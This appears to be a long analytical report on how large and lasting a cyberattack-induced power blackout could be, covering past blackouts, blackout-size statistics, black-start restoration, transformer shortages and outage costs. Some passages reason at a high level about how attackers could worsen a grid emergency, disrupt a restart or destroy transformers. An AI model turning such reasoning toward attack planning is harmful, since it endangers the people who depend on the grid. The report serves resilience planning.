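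Puerto Rico's grid was much smaller, but its blackout after Hurricane Maria lasted far longer. Three months after the storm, the power company reported that only 55% of its customers had electricity. The research firm Rhodium Group counted 3.4 billion lost customer-hours by April 2018, or about 310 million person-days. That is close to the 350 million in the mildest version of the *Business Blackout* scenario, although Puerto Rico has less than a twentieth as many people as the scenario covers.

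A second blackout in Puerto Rico helps separate the effect of physical damage from that of a weak grid. In April 2018 an excavator hit a transmission line and the whole island lost power again. This time most customers had it back in about a day, even though the grid was still fragile and only partly repaired.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and choosing different ones might weaken the pattern. But a broader count supports it. Johansmeyer cites a 2016 conference paper that found only 34 major blackouts worldwide lasting more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, most of them after natural disasters.

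Two outages in the table lasted for days without storm damage on the scale of Puerto Rico's. Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week in 2003, and Texas cut off customers for almost three days, because both were short of working power plants. A grid can be intact and switched on but still unable to supply everyone, so an attack that kept many generators out of service could cause a long outage without destroying any transformers. The outage would probably be partial, because operators could share out the remaining power.

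### How close Texas came to a collapse

Early on 15 February 2021, cold weather shut down so many Texas generators that the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 hertz. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected many of the remaining generators, and the whole grid would probably have gone dark. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers. These cuts eventually removed up to 20,000 MW of demand.

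The load shedding lasted 70 hours because power plants stayed frozen or short of gas. If operators had shed the full 20,000 MW throughout, customers would have gone without 1.4 terawatt-hours, compared with 0.92 in the 2003 blackout. The actual loss was lower because the amount shed varied, but it was probably similar to the loss in 2003. Operators kept the grid from collapsing, but the outage was still among the largest in US history.

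A collapse of the Texas grid would have left about 26 million people without power instead of about 10 million. Officials at ERCOT, which runs the grid, said afterwards that recovery could have taken weeks or even months. The other cascades in the table suggest days, but they are an imperfect guide to Texas. Red Eléctrica reported that Spain began its restart with power from France and re-energised its first substation about ten minutes after the collapse. Texas has only small direct-current links to its neighbours. Many of the generators it kept for a black start had also failed or run into trouble that week, and about 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for two days.

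If a collapse had kept 26 million people without power for an average of three days, the total would have been 78 million person-days. At two weeks, it would have been 364 million, slightly more than in Lloyd's mildest scenario. The shorter outage seems more likely because the weather warmed within a week and most of the equipment was repairable, but nobody has restarted a grid of that size in those conditions.

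Texas also shows how much a few minutes of working control can affect the size of a blackout. In 2003, cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time, 2.4% of what was eventually lost, might have prevented the entire blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Italy could perhaps have prevented its blackout without cutting off any customers. It was using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill into reservoirs, and UCTE found that stopping the pumps was the right response to the first line failure. The Swiss operators asked Italy for a reduction of only 300 MW. They didn't know that they had about 15 minutes to relieve the overload on a second line, which failed after 24 minutes.

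An attacker who stopped operators from monitoring the grid or cutting off customers could turn a near miss of this kind into a collapse. But the attacker would have to be ready to act when the grid was already in trouble.

### How often very large blackouts happen

The Task Force also plotted North American blackouts between 1984 and 1997 and found that very large ones were more common than a normal distribution would predict. In a normal distribution, which describes people's heights fairly well, values far above the average almost never occur. Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that blackouts become rarer only slowly as size increases. The largest blackout in the plot, in the West in 1996, cut off 28,000 MW. A blackout in 2003 was more than twice as large, so the 1996 record was not a reliable upper limit.

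Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law. Above some minimum size, the rate of blackouts larger than x is

rate(x) = C · x^−(α − 1)

where C is a constant and α is the exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as frequent. Under a power law this ratio is the same at every scale, so no size is typical and nothing in the formula sets a maximum.

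Carreras, Newman and colleagues studied North American blackouts in 2004 and found exponents from about 1.3 to 2, depending partly on whether they measured size in power, energy or customers. At an exponent of 2 or below, the theoretical average size is infinite. In practice, the average keeps rising as the record grows, because each new giant blackout outweighs many ordinary ones.

In their 2009 paper *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fitted a power law to the sizes of US blackouts from 1984 to 2002 and got an exponent of 2.3, with a standard error of 0.3. The fit covers only blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers, which were about 59 of the 211 in the data, or 3.1 a year. The largest affected 7.5 million customers.

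Extending that line to a blackout of 150 million customers, close to every electricity meter in the country, gives very different answers within a single standard error:

| Exponent α | Frequency of a blackout ten times as large | Average time between blackouts of 150 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | One-tenth | 210 years |
| 2.3 | One-twentieth | 1,500 years |
| 2.6 | One-fortieth | 10,000 years |

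Even that range is too narrow, because it depends on the power law holding for blackouts twenty times larger than any in the data. With an exponent of 2.3, the formula predicts a blackout of a billion US customers every 17,000 years or so, which is impossible. The real curve must bend downwards somewhere, plausibly at sizes where a blackout would have to cross a boundary between the three interconnections. Clauset and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster than a power law, fitted the same blackouts about equally well. The data cannot show which curve is right for sizes that have never occurred.

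The records also mix storm damage with cascading failures, and the grid keeps changing. The 1965 blackout, which affected 30 million people, led the industry to set up NERC, and the Task Force's first recommendation after the 2003 blackout was to make reliability rules mandatory. Such reforms should make some blackouts rarer, but new kinds of failure also appear that earlier records don't include. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the Iberian collapse the first of its kind.

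The heavy tail is therefore good evidence that a blackout could be larger than any on record, but it gives little support for any particular estimate of how often a national blackout would occur.

### How far accidents can stand in for attacks

Most of the cascades began with something minor. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, reviewed the blackouts of 2003 and found that in each, a rather trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, had combined with other problems, such as equipment already out of service. In India, the first line to disconnect had no fault, but heavy loading triggered the relay meant to disconnect it during one.

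An attacker could start a blackout by disabling many parts of the grid at once, chosen for their effect. Accidents are closer to the random failures that Hines and colleagues simulated, which did far less harm than targeted ones. The record of past blackouts therefore can't show the limit of what a well-chosen attack could do.

Choosing when to strike may help an attacker less than it seems. Italy's grid collapsed at about 3:30 on a Sunday morning, when demand was roughly half its peak, and Spain's collapsed at midday in mild spring weather. The same collapses at peak demand would have cut off more megawatts, but a grid isn't always weakest when demand is highest. In Spain, lightly loaded lines helped to push up the voltage. Digital Substation notes that the operators' own calculations that morning had shown the grid to be N-1 secure, so an attacker would have had to understand the grid's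 condition better than its operators did to pick the weakest moment.

Attackers can also conceal what they have done, so Lloyd's assumed that owners of undamaged plants would wait to reconnect until they knew the cause. The average outage in its mildest scenario is 91 hours, six times the average in 2003. The accidents are evidence against so long a wait, because operators in both Iberia and North America restarted the grid without a full explanation. Spain had restored nearly all its demand by the next morning, but the final report on the Iberian blackout came out almost 11 months after the event. In North America, 40% of the generators that disconnected during or after the cascade never gave investigators useful information about why.

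However, they had no sign of an intruder, so neither restart shows how long engineers would wait if they had found malware.

A blackout can recur if a grid restarts before anyone has fixed the cause, as happened in India. After a heavily used link disconnected, the northern region collapsed at 2:33 a.m. on 30 July, losing 36,000 MW, and operators finished restoring it by 4 p.m. At 1 p.m. the next day, the same link disconnected again, and three regions collapsed. The second blackout was a third larger than the first. An attacker who still had access could try to cause such a repeat on purpose, perhaps several times.

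Repeated attacks would also give defenders information. After the second Indian collapse, the national control centre allowed less power on the links between regions, and the authorities asked for experienced staff in control rooms and power plants for at least a week. The Enquiry Committee described no third collapse. Unlike an accidental cause, however, an attacker might adapt to such measures.

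Storms are a poor model for how long a cyber blackout would last. Maria brought down thousands of poles and wires across Puerto Rico, and crews had to reach and rebuild them one stretch at a time. Hurricane Ida, which Johansmeyer uses as a comparison, left some people in Louisiana without power for nearly 200 hours in 2021 for the same reason. Crews can usually see what a storm has broken, and much of the work is transport and construction. Malware doesn't damage most of that equipment, so the lines may still be standing after a cyberattack while engineers check whether they can trust the controls. Sending more line crews would do little to speed up those checks.

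## How long it takes to restart a grid

FERC notes that most large power plants need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems run on it, so undamaged lines and generators aren't enough to restore power. If no neighbouring grid can supply that electricity, operators have to begin with black-start units, which can start without outside power.

### From a dead grid to reconnected customers

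US rules require transmission operators to keep a restoration plan that identifies their black-start units, the plants those units will start and the routes between them. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) lists what the plans must contain. A restart runs roughly as follows:

1. Assess the damage. Operators find out what still works and open switches, so that returning power reaches only the equipment they choose. If telephone and data links are down, they have to send people to look.
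2. Start the black-start units. These are often small gas or hydroelectric plants. A unit fails at this step if it has no fuel, has frozen or is under repair.
3. Energise a path to a larger plant. A long line with almost no load on it raises the voltage, and a small generator may be unable to hold the voltage down or to start the larger plant's motors. In the South Australian blackout of September 2016, a black-start unit failed to energise the next generator in line, as FERC noted in a 2018 study.
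4. Add demand in small blocks. A generator needs some customers to run steadily, but too many at once drag its frequency down until relays disconnect it.
5. Join the islands. Operators usually build several at once. Before connecting two of them, they have to match the frequencies and voltages, or relays will separate them again.
6. Reconnect the remaining customers. Refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off for hours all start together, so a neighbourhood may draw far more power than usual at first.

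Adding customers is slowest at the beginning. Suppose an island has a single 500 MW generator, with 2,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning parts. Connecting a 10 MW block lowers the frequency by 0.15 hertz per second until the generator responds, by the same formula as for a part of the grid that breaks away. A conventional plant typically takes about 3.5 seconds to respond, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages*, and by then the frequency is about 59.5 hertz. A 50 MW block would lower the frequency below 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding starts in Texas, in less than a second. Once ten such generators are running together, adding 100 MW lowers the frequency no more than adding 10 MW did with one generator.

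One generator in each island has to hold the frequency constant while the others follow. A Texas transmission company told FERC and NERC that nobody had a verified list of generators that could do this job if a black-start unit was unavailable, and that staff at some plants were unfamiliar with the job. In October 2023 the state's regulator approved a rule that makes owners report which of their generators can do it.

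Power from neighbouring grids can shorten a restart, even in Texas, whose direct-current links to its neighbours carry only about 1,220 MW. One generating company said it could start its black-start unit with power from an adjacent interconnection and then switch back to the Texas grid. A transmission company thought that, with some modifications, it could use such connections to create stable islands almost immediately. Both options need the neighbouring grid to have power, so neither would work in a national blackout.

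### Batteries, fuel and communications

Substations, control rooms and telephone networks run on batteries or backup generators during a blackout. Popik estimates that operators lose remote control of roughly half of substations within eight hours. Crews then have to drive to those substations, so a restart gets harder the longer it takes.

Black-start units can run only as long as their fuel lasts. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) surveyed all 11 US reliability coordinators in those two grids. Only three set a minimum for backup fuel, ranging from 12 to 16 hours of running time. Texas requires 72 hours at full output for contracts from 2024, though its grid operator can exempt a unit if too few qualify.

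Sixteen hours may be enough, because a black-start unit is needed mainly until larger plants are running, but it leaves little time to try again if the first attempt fails. Several Texas owners told FERC and NERC that their units burn backup oil faster than trucks can replace it, so a unit could have to stop in the middle of a restart. Owners also need to reach their fuel suppliers, so NERC advised them to check how they would contact truck and barge operators if the usual communications networks were down.

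The greatest weakness in Texas is probably its dependence on natural gas. Most of its black-start units run on gas, and much of the equipment that processes and moves gas needs electricity. The Texas grid operator found in simulations that it had enough black-start units, but it assumed that gas would keep flowing to those units and to the plants they start. Some units can burn oil instead, but not all of those can start on oil without outside power, and some have to start on gas before they switch.

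Cold weather sets another deadline, because the heaters that keep pipes and instruments from freezing may also lose power. NERC found no clear criteria in restoration plans for how long a black-start unit can sit idle below freezing before it needs extra protection.

### How ready the black-start units are

Early reviews were encouraging. FERC and NERC (2016) examined how nine utilities would recover from a widespread blackout, and FERC (2016) called their plans thorough and highly detailed. The 2018 study found that nine volunteer utilities had enough black-start units, even though some had lost units to retirement over the previous decade. But FERC and its partners had looked for utilities with a reputation for competence in this area, so the average utility may be less prepared.

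The standard test of a black-start unit also covers only the beginning of a restart. The unit has to start and energise a dead section of equipment at its own site. In an expanded test, it must also energise the transmission line and start the next plant, the step that failed in South Australia. Utilities that had run expanded tests used the results to correct their plans and computer models. FERC recommended expanded tests wherever feasible but did not make them mandatory.

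Two winter storms then exposed problems that the plan reviews had not. In Texas in February 2021, 23 of the 28 black-start units failed, failed to start or had to reduce output at some point. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 black-start units in the eastern United States, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, had outages. About three-quarters of them ran on gas.

These totals overstate how many units were out at any one time. At about 1:45 a.m. on 15 February 2021, when the Texas grid came closest to collapse, six of the 28 units were out or running below full capacity. They accounted for only 14% of black-start capacity, so operators could probably have begun a restart. They would then have had to keep small, isolated sections of the grid running through several more days of cold and fuel shortages, while other units failed. This makes Texas officials' warning of a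 weeks-long recovery more plausible.

In one sign of improvement, FERC reported no significant disruptions to gas or electricity during extreme cold in early 2026, and credited both its earlier recommendations and federal emergency orders. However, the plants had a live grid to power their heaters. New York's reliability council was still collecting responses to the black-start recommendations that spring. Its *Worksheet for RRS Response to Black Start Study Recommendations* (2026) includes a proposal for gas and electricity experts to study together how a wide blackout would affect gas supplies.

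US rules specify what a restoration plan must contain but set no deadline for restoring power to customers. Britain requires its grid operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. This planning target shows what the government considers achievable rather than how long a real restart would take.

### What a cyberattack adds

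After a cyberattack, operators may not be able to trust the readings on their screens or count on switches to respond to commands, as they generally can in an ordinary restart. An operator who doubts the frequency reading can't safely add the next block of customers. Owners then have to inspect the computers at each site before reconnecting the site, or run it without them. In 2017 the National Academies asked for research into tools to help operators determine whether a failure had a physical or a digital cause and restore control systems and their data.

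Working by hand takes many more people. The Ukrainian crews in 2015 had a live high-voltage grid to reconnect to. In a black start, crews have to open and close switches in a set order as each island grows, and may have to stay on site for hours. In a region with 600 substations and 150 crews, for example, crews could work on only a quarter of the substations at a time if each crew had to stay until its island was stable. Some utilities bring in extra staff for substations and control rooms just to test a single path from one black-start unit to the next plant.

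An intruder who still has access could also disrupt the restart. A new island is fragile, because losing one generator or one large block of customers can bring it down. Suppose it takes six hours to build the first stable island, and the intruder has a 50% chance of making each attempt fail just before it is finished. Operators would then need two attempts on average, or 12 hours. There is a one-in-four chance that the first two attempts fail, and a third would end at 18 hours, too late for a site with 16 hours of backup fuel.

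The blackout also hinders the intruder, whose remote access depends on the same telephone and data networks. Those networks fail as their batteries run down, and operators can disconnect outside links. Malware already inside the equipment would not need a connection, but it could not easily adapt to what the operators did next.

The wait for inspection could matter more than any of this. An invented region has 60 equal plants and a constant demand of 30,000 MW. In an ordinary restart, nobody has power for the first four hours. Power then returns at a steady rate until everyone has it after 24 hours. The average customer waits 14 hours, close to the 15 hours in the 2003 blackout. The table varies only how long plants wait for clearance before they begin their normal restart.

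| Wait for clearance | Half of demand back | All demand back | Average time without power | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 hours | 1 day | 14 hours | 0.4 TWh |
| Three days for one plant in three | 19 hours | 4 days | 38 hours | 1.1 TWh |
| Three days for every plant | 3.6 days | 4 days | 86 hours | 2.6 TWh |
| Three days per plant, with inspectors for only ten plants at a time | 10 days | 19 days | 11 days | 8.0 TWh |

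A three-day wait at every plant lengthens the average outage about sixfold, to 86 hours, even if no equipment is damaged. That is close to the 91-hour average in the mildest version of *Business Blackout*. So the 91-hour figure is believable if clearing a plant takes about three days and every owner waits, as Lloyd's assumed.

The last row shows how much depends on the number of inspectors. Each inspection still takes three days, but most plants wait much longer than that for an inspector. In practice, operators would share out the available power through rolling blackouts instead of leaving the same customers without electricity for weeks.

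In the second row, only a third of the plants use the flawed software. The others restart on time, and the average outage stays under two days. This result depends on having enough black-start units among the plants that don't need to wait for clearance. If all the black-start units need clearance and no neighbouring grid can send power, the whole region has to wait for that clearance.

All three delayed versions may assume too fast a restart, because most substation batteries would be flat after three days and crews could not rebuild the grid as quickly as on the first day. But they may also assume too long a wait before the restart. Operators at the smaller Polish heating plant did not wait until the attackers were gone, and owners in a large blackout would face far more pressure to restart. The hacked British generator did stay off for four days, but its owner had less reason to hurry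 because there was no blackout to end.

The table also assumes that every plant can eventually run. The National Academies noted that NERC has used the term "severe event" for an emergency so catastrophic that complete restoration is impossible. An attack would have to do lasting damage to cause one, because inspections only delay a restart.

### What exercises can show

Nobody has had to restart a grid after an attack, so the closest evidence comes from grid companies' rehearsals. The largest in North America is GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, runs every two years. Companies spend two days responding to a simulated attack using their own emergency plans. Executives and officials then discuss a crisis scenario in a tabletop exercise.

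GridEx VIII ran from 18 to 20 November 2025. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of US public power utilities. *GridEx VIII* (2025), from MRO, the reliability council for the Midwest, reports a 70% rise in participation among small and medium utilities. Total turnout was still below the 2019 record.

The scenario combined a heatwave and a fictional international sporting event with an attack by a hostile state. Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day* describes simultaneous drone attacks, ballistic attacks and vandalism against grid equipment. NERC released its public report, with recommendations from both parts of the exercise, on 2 March 2026, APPA reported. One finding was that utilities were reluctant to stop drones in flight because federal rules treat them like any other aircraft, and that they wanted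 clearer and more consistent guidance, according to Utility Dive. The previous exercise, in 2023, produced recommendations on keeping voice and data links working and on running electricity markets through a long disruption, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

Findings like these are useful because people, rules and telephones can delay a restart as much as equipment can. But they are not evidence of how large a blackout would be, because the designers of GridEx decide what the attackers hit and how well the attack works, based on what they want participants to practise. Lloyd's similarly fixed the borders of its blackout in advance.

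PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington DC, holds drills that focus on restoring power. In the autumn of 2025, participants reported every hour how much generation and demand they had restored. PJM's *2025 Fall Restoration Drills Presentation* (2026) notes that newer operators learned to balance the two, and that some companies found their restoration plans needed more detail. PJM's *2026 Spring Restoration Drill Presentation* (2026) reports that practice with alternative routes between plants went well in the next drill, but that simulator trouble at a few transmission companies complicated the work.

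A drill provides stronger evidence when it exposes a problem than when it succeeds. If a plan lacks a necessary step in a simulator, it will also lack that step in a real blackout, but a smooth simulated restart may depend on fuel, batteries and communications that would fail in practice. Exercises with real equipment remove some of that doubt. *Does practice make perfect?*, an Idaho National Laboratory presentation based on full-scale exercises by cybersecurity teams and grid operators working together, reports gaps between plans and what people managed to do under pressure.

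In 2018, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a trial on Plum Island, off Long Island, as part of a programme called RADICS. Utility crews and security researchers practised a black start on a small physical grid while a team playing the attackers tried to disrupt them. The trial combined several problems that a tabletop discussion can't reproduce, including readings the crews didn't trust and renewed attacks during the restart. But DARPA chose the size of the grid and assumed from the start that it had already collapsed.

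| Exercise | What participants practise | What the designers assume |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx VIII | Emergency plans, communication, decisions by executives and officials | The attackers, their methods and the success of the attack |
| PJM's restoration drills | Starting plants, balancing supply and demand, reporting progress | The state of each company's grid at the start |
| RADICS on Plum Island | Black start while under cyberattack | A collapse that has already happened, on a small grid |

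Exercises could measure how long it takes to check a power plant for malware, which is the most important number in the hypothetical timeline. A utility could place malware in one plant but not in another, then time how long its security team takes to clear each one. Running the exercise at several plants at once would show whether the wait is closer to three days or three weeks when inspectors are scarce.

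## Whether destroyed equipment would keep the power off for months

Crews can restart a grid within days only if most of its heavy equipment still works. A new large transformer can take more than two years to arrive. Forecasts of the longest blackouts, including the claim of an 18-month national one, depend on attackers destroying transformers faster than anyone can replace them. The long delivery times are well documented, but customers might get power back much sooner, because a grid can often work around a missing transformer.

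### Why a large transformer takes years to replace

A large power transformer has copper coils wound around a core of thin steel sheets, inside a tank that is usually full of oil. Utilities order each one with the voltages, capacity and dimensions needed at a particular place in the grid. ARPA-E (2026), the Department of Energy's agency for advanced research, estimated that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design. Factories therefore have little reason to keep finished units in stock, and a spare from one substation may not fit another.

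A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, a grade that wastes little energy as the magnetic field reverses. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the president on infrastructure, called US dependence on foreign electrical steel and foreign-made large transformers a significant national security risk. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimated that imports would make up 80% of the US power transformer supply in 2025.

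Before shipping a transformer, the manufacturer tests it at high voltage and, if it fails, may have to open it up again. The largest weigh about 400 tons, so moving one takes special vehicles and a route with strong enough bridges. Crews at the site then reassemble it, fill it with oil and test it again.

Waiting times for power transformers have more than doubled since 2021. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* put the average at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Its *Making the Connection* (2025) gave an average of 128 weeks for the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks less than in the previous quarter. Generator step-up units, the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, averaged 143 weeks, or 144 according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

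Several later figures are maximums, so they don't show whether the average has changed. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, said waits were still up to 40 months. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. That December, an industry association gave the same maximum for utilities in a press release from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Kelly, Beyer Introduce "Powering America Act" to Strengthen Nation's Electrical Grid* (2026).

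Much of this time is probably spent waiting for a factory slot or for materials. The 2021 average suggests that factories can deliver in about a year when they have fewer orders. If so, this waiting made up about 60% of the 128-week lead time in 2025. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there was no shortage and that a standard substation transformer could arrive within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the drawings. Tarver has an interest in saying so, and the estimate leaves out the initial design work, but it fits the 2021 average.

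After a major attack, manufacturers could fill orders for the damaged sites first. They could also divert transformers meant for new data centres, if the designs were close enough. These measures would help much more if ten transformers were lost than if several hundred were.

Manufacturers also build large generators to order, but engineers can often repair a damaged one. Lloyd's assumes that repairs take 3.5 to 5.5 months on average. A plant with intact generators can be cut off for longer than that if it loses its step-up transformers, because its power may have no other route to the grid.

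### Running without the missing equipment

After the 2013 shooting knocked out 17 transformers at California's Metcalf substation, officials avoided a local blackout by rerouting power around the site, NPR reported. The delivery time for new transformers would therefore have been a very poor guide to how long customers went without power. But an attack on many sites in the same region would leave operators fewer alternative routes.

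Some equipment can also run at reduced capacity, as the Waratah Super Battery in Australia did while a new transformer was on order. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Waratah Super Battery transformer replacement scheduled for Q3 2026 delivery in Australia*, the site was due to return to its full 850 MW by the end of 2026. pv magazine noted that other companies refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive.

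US grid planners already have to consider the loss of equipment that takes a year or more to replace. PJM's *TPL-001-5 Spare Equipment Strategy Data Request* (2026) explains that if a company's stock of spares could leave it without such equipment, a reliability standard requires the planner to study how the grid would perform in the meantime, both normally and after one further failure. The rule is a reason to expect a grid to cope with one missing transformer, but it does not require planners to study the loss of ten at once.

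A hypothetical region illustrates what might happen in that case. It uses 3,000 MW on average and 5,000 MW at its peak, about half as much as New York City. Ten 500 MW transformers normally bring in all its power. An attack disables all ten, but local power plants and lines from other substations can still supply 1,500 MW. Utilities find four compatible spares and need six weeks to move and install them.

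Once operators restart the region, they can supply half its average demand. They rotate the cuts, so a typical household has power about half the time. Over the six weeks, customers go without about 1.5 terawatt-hours, more than in the entire 2003 blackout.

The four spares then raise the supply to 3,500 MW, which is more than the average demand, so operators need to cut customers off only in the busiest hours. If engineers repair three of the damaged transformers within six months, the region can meet its full peak again. New transformers would arrive almost two years after the rationing ended, at the 2025 average delivery time of 128 weeks.

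During those two years, the region would have no spare capacity at peak demand, so another transformer failure on a hot afternoon could bring the power cuts back.

### How much equipment hackers could destroy

The best-known public evidence that a remote command can wreck heavy equipment is the Aurora test, the 2007 experiment at Idaho National Laboratory that Lloyd's relied on. The test damaged a diesel generator far smaller than those in a large power plant, and working protective equipment would have prevented the damage.

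The test showed that such damage is possible, but it is weak evidence that hackers could repeat it at dozens of sites. They would have to defeat the protection at each site, and equipment and settings differ between sites. Some protective devices are also mechanical and have no software to tamper with.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned that "cyberattacks can damage transformers". According to MeriTalk's *GAO Prods DoE to Action on Cyber Risky Grid Transformers*, the Department of Energy estimated that replacing transformers after such an attack could take years. That estimate doesn't cover how many transformers an attack would destroy or how long customers would be without power. No cyberattack on a power grid is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer.

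The number of transformers destroyed matters because spares can replace only a few. Suppose hackers try to destroy ten transformers, with a 30% chance of success on each. If the attempts are independent, they destroy three on average. The chance that they destroy more than the four that the invented region could replace from spares is only 15%, and the chance that they destroy all ten is about 6 in a million. But if all ten transformers have the same flaw in their protection, the attempts may all succeed or all fail together, in which case the chance of losing all ten is 30%. Differences between sites therefore reduce the chance of the worst case more than they reduce the average loss.

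### Spares and reserves in 2026

Some utilities keep no spares because of the cost of buying and transporting them, according to GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023). Others pool theirs through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, run by the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities. A separate programme, Grid Assurance, also keeps equipment for emergencies. *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) describes these programmes as vital but generally limited to specific components for large utilities and transmission owners. They largely leave out electric cooperatives and publicly owned utilities.

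The federal government has considered helping for years. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Department of Energy make plans to support industry reserves and encourage smaller utilities to share transformers. In 2024, NIAC proposed a "virtual reserve", in which the government would support demand for transformers much as it supports crop prices. Utility Dive reported that any transformers the government bought could go to buyers during a shortage. The main aim was to give manufacturers steadier orders, so the proposal would not guarantee a stock of transformers when an attack came.

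Giamo proposed a physical reserve financed by a federal loan, with members paying to use it. Members could draw on it after an attack, or for routine needs if they replaced what they took. This rotation would keep the stock from becoming obsolete. But with waits of more than two years for replacements, a transformer that a member took for a routine project could still be missing when an attack came.

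As of late 2026, federal policy concentrated on production. The Department of Energy's *Office of Electricity Strategic Plan* (2026) calls for more domestic manufacturing and for common designs, but does not propose a national transformer reserve. In *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, Jereza (2026), who heads the Office of Electricity, announced plans for a programme of up to $375 million and expected it to shorten lead times by up to 10%. A 10% cut would take 13 weeks off the 2025 average and still leave a wait of more than two years.

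In October, the Department of Energy offered $237 million to strengthen the grid, including up to $50 million for refurbishing and reusing equipment (*Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026). The refurbishment money may do more for recovery from an attack than the rest, because a refurbished transformer could be available long before a new one. The bill that Beyer and Mike Kelly introduced on 1 December would give manufacturers a tax credit for transformers and their components.

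New factories will also take time. Siemens Energy expects to begin production in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia is due by 2028, according to POWER, but Wood Mackenzie expected supply constraints to last well into the 2030s. U.S. restrictions on foreign-made grid equipment could also delay replacements if they covered many large transformers, because the country imports most of its supply. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reported that manufacturers wanted clearer rules, especially for software and digital products whose origin is hard to determine.

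Standard transformer designs could help sooner than new factories, because each spare would fit more sites. If eight spares fitted the invented region instead of four, the region could meet its full peak demand after six weeks. But identical equipment can share the same weaknesses. Utilities could reduce this risk by standardising the transformers while keeping different control and protection systems.

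### Rationing or a total blackout

Whether the invented region has rationing or a total blackout depends on how many transformers it loses, how many spares fit, and how much power can reach customers by other routes. The table shows the most power the region can supply, ignoring repairs, as a share of its peak demand. Average demand is 60% of the peak.

| Transformers lost, out of ten | Spares that fit | Supply by other routes | First six weeks | After six weeks |
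|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | None | 1,500 MW | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 4 | None | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | None | None | 0% | 0% |

Without spares, the region would face months of severe rationing, but it would not go completely dark as long as some power arrived by other routes. A total blackout could last months only if the region lost all ten transformers and had no usable spares and no other supply. Even then, it would end once engineers repaired the first transformer, though rationing would continue.

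This worst combination is most plausible for a small area that has few power plants and depends on one or two substations. In a large region, the attackers would also have to disable the local plants and the other substations, or keep operators from restarting them. To black out the whole country for months, they would have to do this in all three interconnections.

Less damage would be needed to cause months of rationing across much of the country. If each of the nine substations in the FERC scenario lost 17 transformers, as Metcalf did, the total would be 153, probably far more than utilities could replace with compatible spares. Yet most of the country's power plants and nearly all of its 55,000 substations would be undamaged. The main shortage would be in the capacity to move power between areas, so cities that import most of their electricity would face the longest cuts.

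## What a long blackout would cost

Most estimates of what a large blackout costs fall between $90 and $800 per person for each day without power. The estimates vary mainly because teams used different methods to convert lost electricity into money. The size of the blackout explains little of the range.

### Putting a price on lost electricity

The simplest way to estimate a blackout's cost is to multiply the unserved energy by the value of lost load, which is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity they don't receive. Researchers usually get that value from surveys or by dividing an industry's output by the electricity it uses.

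A blackout in Chile gave economists a rare chance to measure the cost of an outage from what people actually spent. On the afternoon of 25 February 2025, more than 90% of Chileans lost power, most of them until around midnight. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026), in *Zero Energy Day*, found that card payments fell by 35% that day, but that buyers made up about half of the loss over the next four days. Car sales fell by 60% and recovered almost completely, while supermarket sales fell by 25% and recovered less than half of the loss. The lost sales came to $2.17 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) not delivered, or $1.12 after subtracting the purchases people made up later.

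Chile's energy commission had published much higher values. A survey gave $6.43 per kWh for businesses in outages of four hours or more, and dividing output by electricity use gave over $14. The gap is partly because Gonzales and colleagues counted only sales, leaving out lost factory production, discomfort and danger, and they describe their figure as a lower bound. But dividing output by electricity use overestimates the cost, because it treats all of a firm's output as lost for good.

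### Why survey values don't stretch to weeks

Most surveys ask about outages of hours. The outage-cost calculator that Berkeley Lab (the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) provides to US utilities covers local outages of up to 24 hours. For longer ones, researchers from the lab surveyed customers in Puerto Rico, many of whom had lived through outages of weeks or months. Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025), in *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, reported these median costs:

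| Customer | 1 day | 14 days | 14 times the one-day cost | 30 days | 30 times the one-day cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $15 | $200 | $210 | $600 | $450 |
| Small or medium business | $3,700 | $13,000 | $51,800 | $33,000 | $111,000 |
| Large business or public body | $15,000 | $180,000 | $210,000 | $520,000 | $450,000 |

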